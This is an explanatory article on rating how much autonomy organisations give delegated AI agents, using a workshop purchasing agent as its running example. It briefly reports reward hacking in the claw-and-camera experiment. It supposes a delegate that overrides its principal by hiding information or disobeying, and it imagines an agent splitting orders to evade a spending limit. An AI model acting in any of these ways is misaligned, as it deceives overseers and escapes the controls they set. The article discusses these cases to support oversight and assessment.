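# Assessing the autonomy of delegated automated systems by goal, review and resources

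## What it means to delegate to an automated system

Delegating to an automated system means handing work to software or a machine that then makes some of the choices the work involves. The person or organisation that hands over the work is the principal, and the system is the delegate. The term "principal" comes from principal–agent theory, the economics of one party acting for another. The delegate acts for the principal within an assigned scope, and the principal keeps the authority to change or withdraw the assignment. An investor who lets a program rebalance a portfolio is a principal, and so is a hospital that lets software book its operating theatres.

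Delegating to an automated system involves choosing how much control to give up. The principal can dictate each step, or specify a result and let the system choose the steps. Someone can approve every action beforehand, or review a list of them at the end of the week. The system may have only read access to a spreadsheet, or it may have the company credit card. People tend to use one word, autonomy, for all of this, though it also has an older and more ambitious meaning in philosophy.

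### Autonomy as control

Autonomy literally means self-government. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, argues that for machines, governing means controlling, as the Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. An autonomous machine is then one that controls itself, or some relevant part of its own activity. In what Wheeler treats as the demanding sense of the word, an autonomous agent arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in light of experience, which raises hard questions about selfhood and perhaps consciousness. In the mild sense, a system is autonomous when people give it significant control in some domain, as they do with self-driving cars, some weapons and some financial software. Delegation needs only the mild sense, so a company can hand its purchasing to a program without settling whether the program has a self.

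Someone who gives up control over the steps an automated system takes can still control it in other ways. Wheeler draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that nobody controls a thing by controlling every force that acts on it. A good footballer, for example, can use the wind to place a free kick without controlling the wind. Dennett also observed that one can control something that controls itself by controlling the outside factors it responds to. A manager does this by changing the budget that a purchasing program plans around.

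Autonomy also comes in degrees. Wheeler takes up an analysis by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who proposed three axes along which a system can be more or less autonomous: how far its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than from an outside designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. The axes suit Boden's purpose, which is to explain how a mechanism could govern itself, but they are much less useful for deciding what to delegate. A chess program that taught itself the game scores well on learning but cannot spend money or send messages. A payroll script that neither learns nor reflects is a bigger worry to a principal, because the company has connected it to systems that let it send out a month's wages twice.

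### Tools, delegates and fully autonomous systems

Some automation involves no real delegation. The investor Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguish three ways people might relate to AI systems, with delegation in the middle.

Tools are at one end of the range of automated systems. A tool performs particular tasks through an interface built for those tasks, and the user picks each operation. Tallinn and Ngo give two reasons why this arrangement does not suit more general systems. First, no fixed set of buttons can cover everything such a system could do, so people use ordinary language to tell it what they want. Second, a person who asks for a complex piece of work does not list every possible course of action in advance. They may end up knowing very little about the specific actions the system takes, in which case it is odd to describe them as using a tool.

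Fully autonomous systems are at the other end. They acquire goals during training and then pursue them for any length of time. Human preferences may have influenced those goals, but no human needs to control the system or be able to veto its actions. People might build such a system mainly for speed, since it can outpace rivals that wait for human decisions. High-frequency trading already shows this effect on a limited scale, with programs that can carry out only a narrow range of predefined actions.

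Supervised delegation lies between full autonomy and tool use. The delegate works out what people want, then makes and carries out decisions without someone intervening at each step, as a fully autonomous system does. But like a tool, it has no persistent goals beyond the work someone has given it. Under Tallinn and Ngo's rule, an aligned (well-behaved) delegate tries to do only what its principal intends, and interprets those intentions as limited to the tasks the principal has delegated.

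"Tries" makes the rule lenient in one respect, since a delegate that misunderstands an instruction or does the job badly can still satisfy it. "Only" is much stricter. An aligned delegate does not act outside its scope, even when doing so would benefit the principal, and it does not prevent the principal from making a series of bad choices. Although this can make the delegate seem like a poor helper, Tallinn and Ngo defend the restriction because it draws a line well short of full autonomy, and because people can train a system to respect a clear line. A reviewer can usually recognise an action that nobody asked for, but it is far harder to judge whether that action will turn out well over several years.

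A delegated task covers more than the literal words of the instruction. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so a competent delegate, like a competent employee, has to infer the rest from context. But it may not infer so much that it overrides its principal. A system that aimed at its principal's "real" interests might conclude that it understood them better than the principal did, and then hide information or disobey. Tallinn and Ngo therefore add a principle of deference, under which a delegate should not act when its principal has explicitly told it not to. A delegate may still decline to act when told to, for instance if the instruction is illegal.

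On this account, a system is aligned with the intentions of somebody in particular, and several parties may have a claim. The developer wants the system to obey its user within the terms of service, while the government wants it to obey both user and developer within the law. The principal therefore has authority over a delegate within limits that other people set.

The word "supervised" in the name reflects a doubt about training. A system may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training, or it may learn to look good to whoever is scoring it. In one experiment, a human evaluator rewarded a program for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the program learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that the claw appeared to be holding the ball. Tallinn and Ngo conclude that people will have to keep monitoring and evaluating delegates after deploying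 them, and that the difficulty of doing so forces a trade-off between safety and autonomy.

### Who keeps the authority

A rule based on what a system tries to do is hard to apply from outside, as the claw shows. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) instead counts a system as delegated while a mandate over it is in force and as autonomous otherwise, regardless of its motives. A mandate is a record of what the system may do on a principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and other constraints. The principal creates the record and can revoke it.

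An automated system is a delegate if somebody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, whether it generated those goals itself, acquired them in training or received them from someone else. A person who sets a system's goal and then gives up all authority over the system is no longer delegating to it.

Owning a system or being able to shut it down does not by itself make someone its principal. Ferreira distinguishes the power to keep a system running or shut it down from the authority to direct what it does for someone. Different parties can hold these powers, as when a software vendor operates an agent but a customer holds the mandate. The customer can end the agent's authority to act on the customer's behalf by revoking the mandate, while the vendor can end its operation altogether by switching it off.

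This classification differs from everyday usage. A car that people call autonomous is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself. The temperature someone sets on a thermostat is a minimal mandate, since it gives the device a task that the person can change or clear at will. Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated "system" but not an "agent", because it does not assess its situation or choose among responses. For a principal who wants to know what they have handed over, the car and the thermostat belong on the same scale, with the thermostat near the bottom.

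The two accounts usually agree, but they differ in some cases. If a program acquired goals of its own in training that are hard to change, but works under a mandate that its principal can revoke, it is delegated by Ferreira's test and misaligned by Tallinn and Ngo's. A fully obedient program might go on carrying out the instructions of a firm that no longer exists and has no successor. It is trying to do what it was told, but nobody has the authority to tell it anything else, so it is autonomous by Ferreira's test.

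For practical assessment, authority is the better starting point because people can check whether it is recorded and whether someone is entitled to revoke it. This check does not establish that the system will stay within the recorded authority. Ferreira treats that problem separately as agency loss, the gap in value between what the agent did and what the mandate would have favoured. Part of the gap can arise before the agent acts. "Take care of my travel" has to be translated into commitments (watch for trips and book them), permissions (a spending cap, no booking without confirmation) and priorities (punctuality, say), and at each step the system may end up with something other than what the principal meant. Ferreira's account is theoretical, with no experiments, but the definition is useful without them because it specifies who answers to whom.

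Neither account provides a way to measure how much a principal has handed over. The thermostat and an agent that runs a company's purchasing both count as delegated systems.

### Ladders of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. They described ten levels of sharing the work between human and computer. At level 1, the human does everything. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, the human can stop the action before it happens, and at level 7, the computer acts first and reports afterwards. It reports less at levels 8 and 9, and at level 10 it does the whole job without direction. Sheridan and Verplank did not expect undersea work to reach the top level, because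 many tasks occur only once and mistakes are expensive.

SUPERMAN, a remote arm that T. L. Brooks was developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period, illustrates what handing over control then meant. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt by placing the arm on the nut and entering a string of commands: grasp, turn half a circle, pull, and if the pull meets resistance, go back and turn again. When the operator pressed a button, the computer ran the sequence and returned control once the nut was free. The operator delegated only a very small piece of work, with every step fixed in advance, and could stop the arm at any point.

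Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later divided what an automated system does into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a single scale no longer has to describe the whole system. A hospital monitor might collect and interpret a patient's readings by itself while leaving every treatment decision to a nurse. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can impose new demands for coordination. For example, a buyer who no longer writes orders has to keep track of the orders a program writes.

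The best-known scale of automation today is probably the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over as long as those conditions hold, and at level 5 the car can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

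Human-factors researchers have doubted such models for some time. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a system's level of automation to predict how well people and the machine will perform together. It matters less if the scale is only used to describe what a principal has let a system do, though a single scale has a different problem there.

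Two purchasing programs can be at the same level of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder even though few people would be equally comfortable with both. For example, one program monitors a bin of screws. When fewer than 200 are left, it orders 500 more from a named supplier for about $40, and the storekeeper sees the notice within the hour. The other program is told to reduce a factory's running costs. It chooses what to buy and from whom, can sign one-year supply contracts, and sends its notices to a mailbox that a manager opens once a month. Both are at level 7 because they act without asking and report afterwards.

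Rating the four functions separately would show a little of the difference, mostly in how much analysis the factory program does by itself, but it would still leave out the contracts and the unopened mailbox. The driving levels similarly leave out how open-ended the assignment is. A car at level 5, the highest level, needs no human driver anywhere, but it still goes where the passenger tells it to go, so its assignment is about as open-ended as a taxi driver's.

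### Three dimensions in place of one

The two purchasing programs differ in three respects, and a principal can put a rating on each.

Goal abstraction is how much the delegate must decide for itself about what its instruction requires. The screw program has nothing to decide, but the factory program must decide what counts as a running cost, which costs to cut, and how much quality or reliability to give up for a saving.

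Unsupervised action is what the delegate can do before anyone able to stop or correct it has looked at its work. For the screw program this is normally a single order, while for the factory program it is a month of purchases and contracts. Level 7 of the ladder does not show this difference because it concerns whether the computer reports, and an unread report gives no protection.

Resource control covers the money, credentials, computing power, data, equipment and authority that the delegate can use or commit. The ability to buy forty dollars' worth of screws ranks near the bottom of the scale. The power to sign contracts in the company's name ranks much higher, even if the program has no cash to spend, because contracts bind the company to pay later.

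An assessor can rate each dimension on a working scale of four levels, from 1 for the least autonomy to 4 for the most. Goal abstraction ranges from a fixed action to a broad aim, unsupervised action from prior approval of each step to long periods without effective review, and resource control from almost nothing to wide powers to spend, commit and acquire. The scale is illustrative, and no standards body has endorsed it. Its levels show only order, so a 4 means more autonomy than a 2 but not twice as much, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

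A system's autonomy profile is the set of its three ratings in one use, listed side by side. The ratings describe how the system is used as much as the software itself. The factory program would have a different profile in a firm that let it recommend purchases but allowed only a manager to sign contracts. Its capability, meaning what it can do regardless of what it is permitted to do, would be the same in both places. It is debatable whether three is the right number of dimensions and whether they are as separate as they seem.

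### An agent that keeps twenty workshops stocked

An invented example illustrates the dimensions. A company runs 20 workshops and delegates buying their supplies to an AI agent. It instructs the agent to keep the workshops stocked at low cost. The agent has a budget of $60,000 a month, an average of $3,000 per workshop. It may spend up to $2,000 per order and place up to 30 orders a day. Every order goes into a log, which staff read once each working day.

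The company is the principal, and the agent is its delegate. The staff who read the log do so on the company's behalf. The arrangement passes Ferreira's test as long as the company can rewrite or withdraw the instruction. Under Tallinn and Ngo's rule, the agent should not arrange to move two workshops into one building, even if that would save more than any change of supplier, because nobody asked it to reorganise the company. If a workshop manager with the authority to decide insists on an expensive brand of drill bit, an aligned agent may point out the price but does not quietly order cheaper ones.

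The numbers in this arrangement are exact, but the instruction is ambiguous. "Stocked" could mean enough gloves for the week or enough for the winter. "Low cost" could mean the lowest price on today's order or the lowest bill over a year, including the cost of worn-out tools and idle staff. If the company doesn't choose between these readings, the agent will. The company also has to find out whether the ordering software would actually refuse a thirty-first order, because the numbers are so far only rules on paper.

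## Choosing what to rate and gathering the evidence

An assessor should rate a configured system doing a particular kind of action in a particular setting. For the workshop company's purchasing agent, that means the language model together with its instructions, tools, credentials and reviewers, placing orders for 20 workshops. The model alone is the wrong thing to rate because another firm may use the same model to answer customers' questions, with no money to spend, and the workshop company could switch to a newer model without changing its spending limits.

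*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, similarly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way users supervise it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using the five levels that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines by the user's role, from operator to observer. Even a single commercial product could be at level 1 in ordinary chat and anywhere from level 3 to level 5 when it carried out a long piece of research.

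### Rating one kind of action at a time

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) present a scheme for medicine that classifies what they call a task-action pair within the workflow where it takes place. At A0 the system supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it carries out an action after a human confirms it, at A3 it acts by itself within bounds, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. The level depends mainly on whether the system has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises the particular case. An assessor also records how strongly the system influences the decision, how far its actions extend over time and how adaptable its scope is.

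A system moves from A1 to A2 when it starts preparing actions that are ready to execute. Suppose a program monitors patients who take a blood thinner. At A1 it recommends a lower dose, and a doctor who agrees writes the prescription. At A2 the program writes the prescription, but it is not sent until the doctor gives explicit, informed authorisation for that patient.

The program moves from A2 to A3 when it can send the prescription without anyone authorising that case at the time. It is still A3 if the doctor approved a general rule months earlier, such as permission to adjust doses by up to a tenth, because approving the rule didn't involve looking at the individual patient.

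Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports on a draft Utah law that draws a similar line. The state's AI office posted the draft for comment in November 2026, ahead of the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, an assistive system must wait for a licensed provider to decide before it does anything clinical. A directive system can act first and have a provider review the action afterwards, if it follows an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients and choose their treatment without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The draft labels systems, but a system that does several things is easier to describe action by action, as Liu and Liu do.

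The workshop agent compares suppliers' prices, suggests what to stock and places orders. The comparison is information and the suggestion is advice, but the orders are past Liu and Liu's A2–A3 boundary because staff see them only when they read the log. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also has assessors classify a system's functions separately and, if the levels differ, assigns the system the highest level of execution authority among them. This is a cautious way to arrive at one label, but a company deciding what to change would do better to keep the separate ratings.

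Splitting the work into smaller categories is worthwhile only where a rating would change. Buying gloves and buying drill bits can share an autonomy profile, but buying from a new supplier needs its own if the agent has to open an account and accept the supplier's terms.

### Capability, granted autonomy and effective autonomy

After choosing an action to rate, the assessor has to distinguish the system's capability from its granted and effective autonomy. Granted autonomy is what the rules and settings permit. Effective autonomy is what the system can do given how review and access limits work in practice.

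The workshop agent may be capable of negotiating an annual supply contract, but the company has permitted it only to place orders of up to $2,000. If its login to a supplier's website also lets it sign annual contracts, its effective autonomy includes signing them, although nobody intended this. Effective autonomy can also be narrower than what the company granted. A supplier might phone the company to confirm every order above $500, which means a human checks orders the company had left to the agent.

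People's habits can change how much a system does without review even when the software stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users by default to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were evidently still watching. Someone who rated the product from its default settings would have missed these differences.

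Anthropic also concluded that people were letting models do less than the models could handle. In early 2026 the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes, while METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that one Claude model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long the software runs and the second how long a person would need. An agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, so a company should not treat a short run as proof that its agent has little autonomy.

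### How ExxonMobil sets permission below capability

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work, decides how much freedom to give an agent. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. These A levels are unrelated to Liu and Liu's.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company lets it do |
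|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when someone calls it | Run one bounded task each time a person invokes it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Recommend actions that people then carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of individual steps |
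| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers rate capability first, and the result caps the permission, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. They then judge whether the risk at the proposed level is acceptable, given the possible impact, how reversible the actions are, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. For this step, ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaires it already had for other AI projects. If the risk is too high, they go down one level and assess it again. Most applications should be acceptable by A1, where a person starts every task and can correct mistakes directly. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

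One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is rated C3, but the reviewers rate the whole system C4 because a user can ask it to "find and fix data gaps" and it will locate a gap, search job logs for the cause and start a repair. Rating actions separately could therefore miss what the parts do together.

ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, one level below its cap. A badly judged repair can corrupt data that other systems use, so a human supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The company accepted a level as high as A3 because people can check the outputs against independent data and reverse the repairs, although reversing a repair may not help much if another system has already acted on the bad data. The company could also run the system at A2, with people carrying out every repair, and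 later move it back up without reassessing its capability.

A second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in a well.

The cap is a sensible guard against giving a weak system a job it cannot do, but a poor guide to how much autonomy simple software already has. The program that reorders screws when a bin runs low is probably C1, so under the cap it could run only when a person invoked it, yet it places orders unprompted all year. Zheng and colleagues also say that a company may give a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. An autonomy profile has to record the freedom the program has, whether or not its capability seems to justify it.

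The framework also lacks a separate level for effective autonomy. ExxonMobil has technical controls on the data-repair system, including limits on repeated steps and an audit record that nobody can alter. But the system would keep its A3 label even if the supervisor stopped looking at the results.

### Documents, code, settings, logs and trials

The workshop company still does not know whether its ordering software would refuse a thirty-first order in a day. Five sources of evidence are relevant, but none fully answers the question.

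| Evidence | What the company might learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The purchasing policy allows 30 orders a day | Whether any software applies the limit |
| Code | The ordering program counts orders and stops at 30 | Whether the live system runs this version of the code |
| Permission settings | The agent's supplier account has a daily cap of 30 | Whether the agent can use another account |
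| Logs | The agent has never placed more than 30 orders in a day | Whether it has ever tried |
| Trials | The system refused a thirty-first order in a test | Whether the live system has the same settings |

Documents are the obvious evidence for granted autonomy, but rating effective autonomy also requires checking settings and running trials. Logs can raise an estimate of effective autonomy but not lower it. If they show that the agent once placed 31 orders, it can do so, but a year without a thirty-first order may only mean that the workshops never needed one.

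The AI Agent Index shows how much an assessor can learn from documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for information to fill 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments. They found that 20 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and that four ran autonomously without one. They found no information for 227 fields. The gaps were worst in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

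An empty field may reflect missing information rather than a missing control. The Index uses "None found" where the researchers could find no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. The workshop company needs the same distinction. If nobody can find out whether the supplier account has a spending cap, a rating of 1 for resource control would wrongly treat the lack of information as evidence of safety. The assessor should instead record a range, such as 2 to 4, and state what information would narrow it.

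The Index also could not establish how much autonomy a particular customer's agent has. Where a platform lets customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, require approval for actions by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval. Larger catalogues have the same limit. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,436 public tools that agents can connect to, and tracks whether developers are making tools for perceiving, reasoning or acting. This is good evidence of what developers are building, but an assessor still has to find out which tools a particular agent has.

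Code can fill some of these gaps. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications without running them. All ten use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the system can take and the environment it operates in. The other three concern oversight: how tightly the developer has fixed the interactions between agents, how the system involves a human, and how well people can observe what it does.

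The scores come largely from settings in the code. To score human involvement, the researchers looked for a parameter with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent gets the lower autonomy score if it always consults the user and the higher score if it never does. To score the environment, they checked whether the agent's code runs in a Docker container, an enclosed space that prevents the code from directly changing the host machine. Eight of the ten applications reached the higher level for actions, typically because they could run arbitrary code, and seven reached it for human involvement. None reached it for observability, because all of them kept at least some logs.

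A setting's name can be misleading. In AutoGen, an agent set to consult a human "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. Developers can also add tools that do not appear in the framework's standard settings. Cihon and colleagues did not score how specific the agent's goals are, because that depends on the model and on how people use the application. To rate goal abstraction, an assessor has to read the instruction the principal gave.

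Logs cover what happens after release. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, an agent's individual requests to use a tool, and estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. The Claude model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which would make oversight look better than it was. But Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the results later, so some agents may have seemed more autonomous than they were. A company examining its own agent is much better placed because it can follow an order from instruction to delivery and find out who reviewed it along the way.

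Trials can reveal behaviour that an assessor would not predict from any of the other sources, such as an agent that might split a $3,000 purchase into two orders to stay under a $2,000 limit. Cihon and colleagues point out that running an agent costs more than reading its code and can cause harm during the test. The workshop company could use a dummy supplier to avoid buying 31 boxes of gloves, provided it then checks that the live account has the same limits.

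The company should be more careful about relying on what staff say. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using an AI agent for the same data-science task. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the work. A manager who sincerely reports checking every order may therefore be describing what they intend to do rather than what they actually do.

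### Whether two assessors would agree

Two assessors can give different ratings based on the same evidence. To find out how often this happens, a company can ask them to rate the same cases independently. Suppose two assessors each rate the same 50 purchasing agents on one dimension and give the same level to 35 of them. They agree 70% of the time, but some of those matches would have happened by chance.

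Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for luck. The calculation starts with how often each assessor uses each level. Say the first puts 30 agents at level 2, 10 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, while the second puts 25 at level 2, 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4. If they had handed out these ratings at random, both would have chosen level 2 in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, level 3 in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% and level 4 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 40%, and

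kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

Chance would account for 20 matches, leaving 30 cases in which the assessors could do better than luck. They agreed on 15 of those 30, which gives a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.5 "moderate", but in practice the company has 15 agents out of 50 whose rating depends on who assessed them. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, so two assessors who trust the same out-of-date manual can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

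Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 as no worse than one between levels 3 and 4. Weighted versions count larger disagreements more heavily, and the choice of weights can change the result a good deal. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. Their scores gave a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which penalise disagreements by the square of their distance. With only seven cases, changing one rating could move the quadratic figure by about 0.13.

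Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the cases belong at one level. If both assessors put 45 of the 50 agents at level 4 and the other five at level 3, chance agreement is 82%. They could then agree on 44 agents and still have a kappa of only 0.33. Other statistics give different results on such lopsided data. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) compared a program's classification of 200 papers with reference labels and reported a kappa of 0.618, but 0.843 on an alternative called Gwet's AC1. It is therefore best to choose the statistic before seeing the ratings, and to publish the raw counts beside it.

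Cihon and colleagues tested their scheme by having three raters score ten AutoGen applications. Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows more than two raters. Agreement was highest on how the agents interact (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65), and somewhat lower on the environment (0.60). It fell to 0.47 for observability, partly because the raters found it hard to distinguish logs that help a developer from information that helps a user. It was lowest, at 0.30, for the actions a system can take. This is a problem for rating resource control, which depends heavily on what an agent's tools let it do, although ten applications are too few to estimate the figure precisely.

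Ma and colleagues had two coders use a five-level scale to rate how much each of 20 participants delegated. The coders chose the same level in only half the sessions, but were never more than one level apart, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.65. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 experts rated occupational tasks rather than working systems. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was 0.539 for how far current AI could automate a task and 0.511 for how much human involvement the task would need.

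The best agreement between raters comes from a task that was easier than assessing a live system. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, classified software developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They used a five-level scale with explicit rules, such as which level to choose if the developer insisted on approving each action. Two researchers recoded 67 sets of answers and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. The explicit rules probably helped, but both coders also had all the evidence in a few sentences of text, which someone assessing a live purchasing system rarely has.

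Liu and Liu say that their clinical scheme still needs an independent test of agreement between raters, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question to future work. For the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields by discussion. This is a useful check on facts, but it doesn't produce a measure of agreement comparable to a kappa. Nobody has tested agreement on the four-level working scale either, so a company that adopts it should have two people rate its agents separately, at least at first.

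Two assessors may disagree because they rated different things. If one gives the workshop agent a 2 for resource control and the other gives it a 4, they should check whether one rated the company's $2,000 limit and the other rated what the supplier's website will accept. If so, rewording the scale's levels would not resolve the disagreement.

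## Rating how abstract the goal is

The workshop company could give its purchasing agent an instruction at any of the four levels of goal abstraction. The one it chose, to keep the workshops stocked at low cost, is at level 3.

| Level | What the principal states | An instruction to the purchasing agent | What the agent still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An action | "Order 500 pairs of medium nitrile gloves from our usual supplier for workshop 7" | Nothing that matters |
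| 2 | A task with a known method | "Every Friday, bring each workshop back up to 500 pairs of gloves, from the cheapest approved supplier" | Details, such as what to do when two suppliers charge the same |
| 3 | An outcome, with the method left open | "Keep the workshops stocked at low cost" | What to buy, how much to hold, and how to weigh price against quality |
| 4 | A broad aim | "Use our purchasing to make the workshops more competitive" | Which outcomes to pursue in the first place |

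At level 2, whoever chose the figure of 500 pairs had already weighed the cost of storing gloves against the risk of running out, so the agent never has to make trade-offs between things the company cares about. At level 3 the agent makes those trade-offs itself, for every item in 20 workshops.

At level 4 the agent also chooses what to aim for. It might decide that competitive workshops are the ones that finish repairs fastest, and fill the shelves with spare parts. Or it might decide they are the ones that charge least, and stop buying anything customers wouldn't miss. Both are fair readings of the instruction, but a company that was delighted with one could be appalled by the other. The company can check whether the agent followed a level 3 instruction by looking at the shelves and the bills. Checking is harder at level 4, because the agent has partly decided what counts as success.

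### Listing the choices an instruction leaves open

The table's descriptions are enough for easy cases. In harder ones, an assessor can list the choices the instruction leaves open, strike out those that rules or context settle, and ask which of the rest would matter to the principal. Suppose the workshop company has a list of approved suppliers and a safety manual that specifies protective equipment, and the agent can read both.

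| Choice left open by "keep the workshops stocked at low cost" | Do rules or context settle it? | Would the company mind which way it went? |
|---|---|---|
| Which grade of safety gloves to buy | Yes, the safety manual does | |
| Which suppliers to consider | Yes, the approved list does | |
| What time of day to place orders | No | No |
| Whether to buy boxes of 50 or 100 | No | No |
| How many weeks of stock to hold | No | Yes |
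| Whether "cost" means today's price or the year's bill | No | Yes |
| Which workshop goes short when the budget runs out | No | Yes |

In each of the three remaining choices, the agent has to trade one thing the company wants against another, so the instruction is at level 3. It isn't at level 4, because none of the choices would let the agent pursue any goal other than stocked workshops and low bills.

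The number of open choices doesn't determine the level. An instruction could leave fifty box sizes open and still be at level 1, while a single decision about which workshop gets less than it needs could put an instruction at level 3.

Assessors may disagree about whether context settles a choice. One check is to imagine giving the same instruction and background papers to two competent buyers who cannot talk to each other. If both would buy the same gloves, but one would stock enough for a week and the other enough for three months, the context settles which gloves to buy but not how many. The agent must also have access to the background, so a paper safety manual doesn't count if the software can't read it.

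To find out whether a choice matters, the assessor can describe two results that both satisfy the instruction and ask the principal which is better. If the principal doesn't care, the assessor removes the choice from the list. If the principal has never thought about it and can't say, the assessor keeps it, because the agent will have to make the choice anyway.

The company can also use the list to lower the rating. It could tell the agent to hold two weeks' stock, to compare products by the cost of a year's use, and to serve the workshop with the fewest days of stock first when money is short. That would bring the instruction down to about level 2. But someone at the company would then have to judge correctly that two weeks' stock suits all 20 workshops all year.

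### Long and difficult tasks can have exact goals

A task may take days, involve thousands of steps or be too hard for most experts, and still leave the delegate almost nothing to decide about what the principal wants. This is easy to overlook because METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of what AI agents can do, is based on task length.

METR paid people to attempt a set of tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that two people finished in four and nine hours would count as six hours (the square root of 4 × 9). It then gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated the length of task at which each model would succeed half the time. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this length had doubled roughly every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2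 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was at least 16 hours. That was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR had already acknowledged in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that relatively few tasks in its improved set could challenge the newest models. The 16 hours, like METR's estimate of nearly five for an earlier Claude model, are hours of human work, although Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as able to "work for" that long.

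The newsletter Understanding AI describes one of METR's longer tasks, which takes human programmers about eight hours. The programmer has to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while "preserving all functionality". This is a full day of skilled work, but the instruction specifies the result, the method and the main constraint, so it is at level 2 on the working scale.

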